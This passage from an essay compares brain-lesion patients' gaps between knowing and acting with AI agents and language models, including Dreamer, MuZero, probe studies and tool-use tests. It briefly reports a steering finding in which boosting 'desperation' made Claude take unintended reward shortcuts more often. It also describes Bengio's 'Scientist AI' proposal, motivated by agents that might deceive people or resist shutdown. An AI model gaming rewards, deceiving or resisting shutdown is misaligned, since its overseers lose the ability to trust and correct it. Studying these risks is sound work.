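Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules, but denies that this discredits inferring separate modules from them. No evidence in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain it better than the available alternatives, and further evidence can change which explanation is best.

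One of his examples comes from memory research. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM fitted this view. After surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Elizabeth Warrington then told Shallice about KF, a man with a head injury who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words at a normal rate. Shallice told her that this was theoretically impossible. A theory with two routes into long-term memory had a good explanation for KF and the old theory did not, though the case did not prove that a second route exists.

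Davies adds that the location of the damage can strengthen such an argument. If a single system weakened by different amounts produced a double dissociation, there would be no particular reason for each deficit to follow damage in a different place. Gläscher and colleagues found such a difference in a large study of patients, and chance and the selection of striking cases can't easily explain it. But the study separated choosing by value from mental control, not from prediction.

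Experiments on imagining the future come closest to showing a double dissociation between predicting and valuing. With an examiner's help, vmPFC patients described an imagined future moment normally, but most studies found them impatient about money. People with medial temporal damage had trouble describing such moments but were not unusually impatient. This pattern is hard to attribute to task difficulty.

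Its weakness is that people could answer the money questions without predicting anything, and the descriptions did not require anyone to say how likely an event was. The results are good evidence that constructing a scene and weighing stated rewards can be impaired separately. To learn whether prediction and evaluation can also be impaired separately, an experimenter would have to ask both groups to predict for themselves what each option leads to, record their predictions, and then let them choose.

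The conclusions drawn from such results would still depend heavily on the competing explanations. Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. Davies defends the method, but that defence leads to much the same practice.

### Two artificial agents

Engineers who build an agent know which parts predict and which evaluate, so they can check how far the four kinds of separation occur together. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents, keeps these parts fairly distinct. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced its third version, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. This version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of lessons.

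Dreamer has three networks. The world model compresses what the agent sees into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the actor chooses the actions. The critic and the actor learn mainly from imaginary sequences of states, up to 16 steps long, that the world model generates.

Evaluation is only partly separate from the world model. The part that predicts immediate reward belongs to the world model and trains along with the rest of it. The critic and the actor also receive only the world model's internal state, so any damage to that state would harm evaluation as well as prediction.

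Hafner and colleagues tested how much Dreamer's world model depends on reward to learn. On 14 tasks, they stopped errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the model's internal state. In a separate test, they did the same with errors in reconstructing what the agent had seen. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction, so most of what its world model learns from experience is useful for the task but is not about reward. However, a later variant, *MuDreamer* (2024), learns without reconstructing its input.

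A trained Dreamer should play as well as before if its critic is deleted, because during play the actor picks each action without looking ahead or using the critic or the predicted reward. The agent should have trouble only when it needs to learn something new. An investigator who damaged each part in turn and watched the agent play would therefore miss an evaluation module that its designers had built in. Something similar might explain why vmPFC patients cope fairly well with familiar choices and badly after a reversal, though there is no direct evidence that the brain works this way.

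MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, separates evaluation from its world model much less. It reached superhuman performance at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero's designers never trained this model to predict what the agent would see next. They trained it to predict only the rewards, the value of each position and the moves that a search would favour, and they used the errors in these predictions to train all its parts together.

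Such a model is based on *value equivalence*, the idea that a model is good enough for planning if it assigns the right value to every plan, whatever else it leaves out. For the man with two business offers, it would have to arrive at 2 and 7, but it need not represent the pay and the loss separately. If he then stopped caring about losses, a model without that separation would have no figure for the loss to multiply by the new weight. Such a system is unlikely to produce a forecast that carries no value, because its training doesn't reward representing consequences that don't affect the score.

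He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and compared what the agents' models predicted with what really happened. The predictions were almost perfect a step or so ahead when an agent behaved as it usually did, but they got worse further ahead and for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In two of the games, models saved early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better strategies that the same agents learned later.

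This limited what the agents could gain from planning. In one test, the researchers removed the agent's learned preferences among moves, so that it searched all of them equally, and replaced its value estimates with random play inside the model. The search partly worked in a game of balancing a pole on a cart and failed completely in the other two games. It did better when the learned preferences guided it, apparently because they kept it to actions that the model predicted well. The researchers suspect that the model helps MuZero mostly by giving it a richer basis for estimating values and choosing moves. They tested only small games and caution that systems with other training goals may behave differently.

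A person who resembled MuZero would foresee the results of what he was already inclined to do, but his predictions about everything else would be unreliable. Dreamer partly shares this problem, since it learns from the situations its own actor gets it into. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn about the world from internet videos. An agent that did this before it had received any reward would come closer to learning its predictions separately from its values, although the videos would still reflect what people thought was worth recording.

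## Knowledge, value and action in artificial networks

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and only later reward it for good answers. Before the rewards begin, the model can already describe the usual consequences of a bad investment, though it has never had anything at stake. Researchers can switch off the same 1 per cent of its units in a hundred identical copies and then switch them on again, whereas neurologists have to study whatever damage a tumour happens to cause.

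### Units that predict success

Some language models seem to contain a small set of "value neurons". Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for them in the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each number in the list a neuron. They trained a small separate network, known as a *probe*, to read the list while the model worked on a problem and to estimate

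*value = probability that the finished answer will be correct*

The probe learned from the difference between each estimate and the next one, or between the last estimate and the actual result. Dopamine neurons seem to signal the same kind of prediction error. Xu and colleagues then removed the inputs that the probe used least, and its estimates stayed about as good with fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs left.

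Those estimates were modestly accurate before the model started its answer. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the trimmed probe rated the solvable one higher 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and predicting from the length of the question alone gave 62.

To find out whether the model itself needs these units, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in the second layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its scores changed as follows:

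| Test | What the model has to do | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Solve competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recall facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recall facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing a random 1 per cent of units in the same layer left the MATH500 score almost unchanged. So did zeroing the units that mattered most to a second probe, trained to predict the next word rather than the chance of success. Zeroing the first probe's most important units appears to have removed much of the model's reasoning but left its knowledge of facts intact.

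However, "value" here means an estimate of one's chance of success, which the four-step scheme counts as a prediction rather than as caring about the outcome. A student may be sure that she will fail tomorrow's exam and not mind, and a probe that measured her confidence would not detect her indifference. In these experiments a correct answer always earned the reward, so the results can't distinguish the chance of success from the worth of the situation, which were the same number.

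The damage also had nearly the opposite effect from EVR's, since the model mainly lost the ability to solve problems, which he had kept.

It isn't certain that the units are specially connected with reward. Xu and colleagues call their experiments "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". A probe trained on a different set of answers might pick out different units. Some of the units may matter only because their activations are very large, so zeroing them disrupts everything the later layers do. Zeroing units chosen by Wanda, a standard method that takes account of how active they are, lowered the MATH500 score by 27 points in the third layer, though by only 9 on average over four layers.

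Solving a mathematics problem also takes far more words than naming a fact. If the damage gave each word a 1 in 500 chance of sending the model off course, a five-word answer would stay on course 99 per cent of the time and a 300-word solution only 55 per cent. A general disturbance could therefore look like a selective loss of reasoning. With the "value neurons" in the fifth layer zeroed, the model scored 1.2 per cent on MATH500, which looks more like a collapse than a selective deficit. Finding other units whose removal impairs factual recall but spares mathematics would greatly strengthen the case for specialisation.

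### A known wall and a step into it

A closer parallel to the card game needs separate measures of what a model represents about its situation, what it favours and what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each step, it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and moved one square.

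Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, comparing the move the model made after reasoning with the move it gave when made to answer immediately. They used probes to estimate, from the model's hidden state, its "belief" about its position, the key and the door. They inferred its "values" from its moves, giving high values to squares it tended to move to.

They then asked how much value each move gave up, and split this loss, or regret, into two parts:

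*expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information*

Suppose the probes give a 60 per cent chance that the agent is at a spot where going left is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, and a 40 per cent chance that it is at a spot where these values are reversed. Going left then has an expected value of 6, and going right 4. An agent that knew where it was could always get 10, so an agent that goes right has an expected regret of 10 − 4 = 6. Of this, 4 comes from not knowing where it is, since even the best choice without that knowledge has an expected value of only 6. The other 2 is the belief–action gap, the loss from not making the best move given what the agent believes.

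| Average over all decisions | Answering at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise. In situations outside their training data, the probes placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent after. So a more precise representation of the maze apparently doesn't explain the model's better choices.

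The inferred values are the weak point of this analysis. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately to moves made before and after reasoning. The values predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. If the values barely predict what the model does, acting against them is poor evidence that it acts against its own preferences. And because the values are inferred from the moves, a model that moves more consistently after reasoning may show a smaller gap between the two, whatever made it more consistent.

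The beliefs may also appear vaguer partly because of where the probes were applied, which was the last few words of the model's reasoning. The maze was still in the input, so the model could look up its position again, and the position did not have to be stored in those last words.

Three examples don't depend on the inferred values. In each, the model moved into a wall, although when questioned it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This resembles the three patients who named the bad decks and kept taking cards from them. But the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and they questioned the model in a separate run, which is a little like asking a patient about the decks on another day.

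They also tracked the model's preferred move by interrupting its reasoning and making it answer. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through, then kept writing. In the decisions where they also asked it about the maze, its preference changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether its answers about the current situation were correct. Most changes in preference therefore didn't come from correcting or making a mistake about the maze.

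Changing the text strongly influenced the model's choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen less than a 70 per cent chance. Even when that chance was 95 per cent or more, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6 per cent of the time.

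Changing the hidden state directly did much less. A probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was from its activity over the last dozen words or so. But pushing that activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more than a random push of the same size. Replacing all of the activity with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might work better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that behaviour depends on information about value just because that information can be found in a brain scan or a network.

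### The right calculation and the wrong button

In the maze, researchers had to infer what the model knew. It is simpler to have the model write down the correct calculation and see whether it follows that calculation. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2, a family of small Google models from 2024. The model played a game with several buttons that gave different average rewards, and had 50 presses to win as much as it could. Like the Iowa Gambling Task, the game favors trying every button before settling on one.

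The researchers asked the model to use a well-known rule for such games, which gives each button a score. In its usual form the score is

*average reward from the button + √(2 × ln(all presses so far) ÷ presses of this button)*

The second part is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. After 22 presses, a button averaging 0.5 over 20 presses scores about 1.06, and one averaging 0.3 over only two presses scores 2.06, so the rule selects the less-tried button. Any button that hasn't been pressed comes first.

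The 27-billion-parameter model's written calculation identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. But when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of these cases (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction), it made a "greedy" choice, pressing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

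Unlike the patients in the card game, who returned to decks that lost money, the model stuck with a button that had given good rewards instead of trying a new one, since a greedy choice differs from the right one only while some buttons are untried. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the rule. It could evidently act on what it had learned about rewards, and its main weakness was exploration.

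The model was also instructed to follow the rule, so its failure to do what it had just worked out is closer to goal neglect than to a failure of valuation. A better comparison than EVR may be Zav., who could say how many times to shake hands but then shook many more times.

When one button appeared repeatedly in the record of earlier presses, the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, chose it 96 per cent of the time even if it gave poor rewards, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model. This repetition looks like the perseveration of Milner's card sorters, but Schmied and colleagues think it comes from training on text, which teaches a model to continue patterns.

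Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for what they won. Both models came closer to the best possible play, and the smallest one tried more of the buttons and copied less. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. They conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the largest model, which they did not train, so the smaller models' improvement is only indirect evidence.

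Newer and larger models also have a version of the problem. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 of them on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required an outside tool, such as a weather service, some, such as translation, required none, and others combined steps of both kinds. The researchers asked each model which tools a task needed. Separately, they had it do the task and recorded which tools it used.

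Several models come in a standard version and one that reasons at length before answering. The percentages below, calculated from the published results, show how often two of these models used the wrong tools on tasks for which they had named the right ones or correctly said that none was needed.

| Model | Tasks that need tools | Tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 45% | 22% |
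| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 11% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6% | 94% |

So reasoning narrows the gap when the model should act and widens it when the model should hold back. The 22 per cent for the standard Qwen model is unreliable, because the model correctly answered that no tool was needed in only about 32 of the 398 tasks. Reasoning also doesn't always help with tasks that need tools. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, named the right tools for nearly all of these tasks but misused them almost half the time. On mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the right tools and then used the wrong ones 57 per cent of the time.

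Using an unnecessary tool is a mildly bad decision. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96 per cent of the tasks that needed no tools, and a person who checks a sum on a calculator isn't acting against her better judgment in any serious sense. The behaviour is more like a strong habit, which developers perhaps encouraged by rewarding models for using tools successfully.

If the gap lies between plan and action, training could reward each separately. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that search scientific papers and correctly conclude that the answer is in another section, but then repeat the same search. The researchers made the models write a plan first and rewarded the plan separately. The models then took fewer steps and answered no less accurately, though the study mainly measured accuracy and efficiency, not how often a model acted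 on its conclusions.

### Adding an emotion

Damasio argues that the patients' knowledge didn't guide their choices because it no longer came with a feeling. If models have a similar problem, adding something that works like a feeling might help. Glover (2026) tried this in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* with Gemma 3 1B, a model with only a billion parameters.

Glover first found 310 patterns in the model's hidden state that were active on emotional texts, such as those about grief or joy, and nearly inactive on neutral ones. When the model read about a bad experience, he recorded the most distinctive patterns and combined them into an "echo". He later added the echo to the hidden state while the model wrote about a similar situation.

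Glover calls his decision test a simplified gambling task, but it involved no cards, no feedback and no learning. The model chose between a blue path, on which earlier travellers had come to harm, and a red path, on which they had travelled safely. It also had a strong liking for the colour blue and for whichever option came first. Glover gave it a written account of the past, the echo, both or neither:

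| What the model got | Glover's comparison | Choices of the safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A person with amnesia | 20% |
| The echo only | No human equivalent | 22% |
| The written account only | A vmPFC patient | 52% |
| Both | A healthy person | 80% |

Each figure comes from 40 valid answers. The echo had no effect on its own but made the written account more effective. Glover presents this as a replication of Damasio's main finding.

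The echo may have changed choices simply by disrupting the model. It had an effect only when it was about a fifth as large as the model's normal activity, and at that strength about half of the answers drifted into irrelevant stories. A disturbance this large may have weakened the model's preference for blue, so that the written account determined the choice. The echo alone didn't overcome that preference, but this could be because nothing favoured red without the account. Comparing the echo with a random disturbance of the same size would test this explanation directly, but Glover reports no such comparison. If random noise plus the written account also produced 80 per cent, the emotional content of the echo would be irrelevant.

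In another test, the model continued stories set in places that resembled, to varying degrees, one where it had "experienced" danger. A different model, which was not told the conditions, rated how threatening the stories were. The echo alone made the threat rise more steeply with the resemblance, but the written account had a larger effect, and adding the echo to it did not increase that effect. So a model without the echo could use what it had read to write an appropriately fearful story. The echo mattered only for the choice between two paths, where the model's preference for blue interfered.

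Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment with the complete card game in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, testing four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Before the game, the researchers had each model imagine a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. Each model then rated its own state on scales of pleasantness and arousal, and the ratings fell in roughly the same regions as people's. Each model played through three programs that differed in how they stored and used earlier results. Each combination of model and program played 18 times per emotion, and also played with no induced emotion for comparison.

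Over the first 40 cards, the models learned to prefer the good decks. On average, induced emotion had no significant effect on their choices. Anger did change early play for some combinations of model and program, but not in a consistent direction. With one program, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 cards sooner under induced anger than in the neutral condition, while gpt-oss-20b with the same program settled later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards. With so many combinations, a few striking differences could also be due to chance.

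This is weak evidence against Damasio, because the experiment comes closer to testing the "affect as information" theory of mood. Unlike a somatic marker, anger about an imagined scene isn't tied to any particular deck. Glover's echo fits Damasio's idea better because it came from a related experience, but his experiment had weaker controls.

It is doubtful that either experiment induced anything like an emotion. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and argued that they work as "functional emotions", but did not claim that Claude feels them. According to Glover, strengthening the representation of desperation made the model 14 times as likely to get its reward by an unintended shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the representations influence what the model writes, but objects that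 they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. By that standard, Glover's echo is only a bias towards certain words and choices.

### How far the comparison with patients holds

Both patients and models can say something correct and still fail to act on it. The three card players, gpt-oss-20b walking into a wall and Gemma pressing the wrong button all show this. An examiner who only asked questions would overestimate how well either would choose.

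But the patients lost a connection that used to work. The models in these experiments were undamaged, and some may never have learned to connect what they write with what they do. This makes them more like beginners than patients. Reinforcement learning improves their choices, whereas EVR played the card game four times without improving.

The models' deficits also vary. Gemma explores too little, Claude uses tools it doesn't need, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes makes a move it has called impossible. None of these failures shows that the model predicts an outcome correctly and gives it no weight. The patients also had trouble outside the laboratory, with their jobs, savings and marriages, and a model has no such life in which to look for the same pattern.

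The resemblance to abulia is even more superficial. A language model does nothing until somebody prompts it and then performs well, like the businessman who played good bridge once other people got him started. But he was awake all day and had formerly started things himself, while a model without a prompt isn't running at all. The added sentences in the maze experiment also changed the model's choice even when they recommended the second-best move. In contrast, the son's order released an action that his father presumably already intended, and nobody has shown that patients with auto-activation deficit adopt whatever goal a bystander suggests.

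A better equivalent of a vmPFC lesion would remove valuation from a model that already has it, and check what is left. For example, a model could play a game in which one button tends to bring red tokens and another blue ones. It would learn by playing that red tokens gain points, and later that they lose points. The experimenter would identify the units that carry value, whose activity reverses when red turns from good to bad, and separate them from units that predict which token a button will bring, whatever it is worth. The experimenter would then switch off the value units and let the model keep playing.

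If the damaged model correctly reported that the left button brings red tokens and that red tokens lose points, but pressed it as often as the right one, it would resemble the three card players. The model would have to learn what the tokens are worth from play, because if its instructions included "red loses points", it could simply repeat them. The experimenter should also switch off equally active units elsewhere to rule out a general disturbance. A lesion of the prediction units should have the reverse effect, leaving the model unable to predict what a button brings but able to choose well once told.

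Such an experiment would avoid the confusion over "value neurons", because the worth of an outcome would change while the chance of getting it stayed the same. Its result would still depend on how the researchers choose the units. The location of stroke damage depends on the artery affected, not on which cells track value. Researchers who search thousands of units for a set with a particular effect are likely to find one, so they should check that the same units have the same effect in a new game. They should also change what the tokens are worth after the damage, because an agent may play equally well without the part that taught it what to value, as Dreamer's critic illustrates.

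Imitating auto-activation deficit would require an agent that can act or decline to act without a prompt. After the damage, it should still rate the better option higher, often do nothing when left alone, and choose correctly once told to pick one. None of the experiments described here comes close to that.

### Predictors without goals

Some researchers hope to build a system that predicts well but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed one in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that capable AI agents might pursue unintended goals, deceive people or resist being switched off. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty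 as probabilities.

Such a system could help scientists and also guard an ordinary AI agent. Whenever the agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and another program would block the action if the probability was too high. In the four-step scheme, Scientist AI would only predict, while people would do the valuing by defining harm and deciding how much risk to accept.

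Critics of such proposals object that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it which email would most likely persuade an official to approve a contract, send the email, report the reply and ask for the next step. A short program could do this thousands of times a day. The user would then supply the goal, and the predictor everything else. Companies also have a strong incentive to do this, since customers pay for finished work, not just forecasts.

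Predictions can also change what they describe. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the system had instead predicted that the bank would survive, that might have been equally accurate. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which prediction to give, and a system that learned from the results of its own published forecasts might come to favour events it could bring about. Bengio and colleagues would remove this incentive by not rewarding the system for what happens after it answers, but its forecast could still lead depositors to withdraw their money.

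The human cases are only partial evidence in this debate. On tests, EVR described consequences well but reported feeling very little, which makes it more plausible that a system could foresee consequences without being moved by them. But he still had preferences, however unsteady, so he wasn't a pure predictor. Patients with similar damage may also picture the future poorly.

His history also shows that weak valuation doesn't make a person harmless, since he kept making ruinous decisions instead of becoming a detached adviser. A system that predicts well, gives little weight to harm and can act would be more dangerous than one that can't act, so the safety of Scientist AI depends heavily on keeping it away from bank accounts, computers and people who will do whatever it recommends.

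People with abulia are closer to the proposal in one way, since some start almost nothing on their own but do well when prompted. They also illustrate the critics' main worry, because what such a person does all day depends largely on who prompts them.

The two Iowa patients injured in infancy grew up with little feeling for punishment and learned little about how other people think and behave. This may mean that people need to feel punishment to learn such things, but a machine doesn't. Its training adjusts it after every wrong prediction, whatever the subject, and the text it learns from already contains what other people noticed because it mattered to them. Someone still has to choose the text and the questions, and a system that chose its own experiments would need some measure of which answers are worth having. Bengio and colleagues could limit that measure to how much an experiment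 would reduce uncertainty. The system would then have something like a preference for information, and its designers would have to make sure that it didn't pursue information at the expense of everything else.
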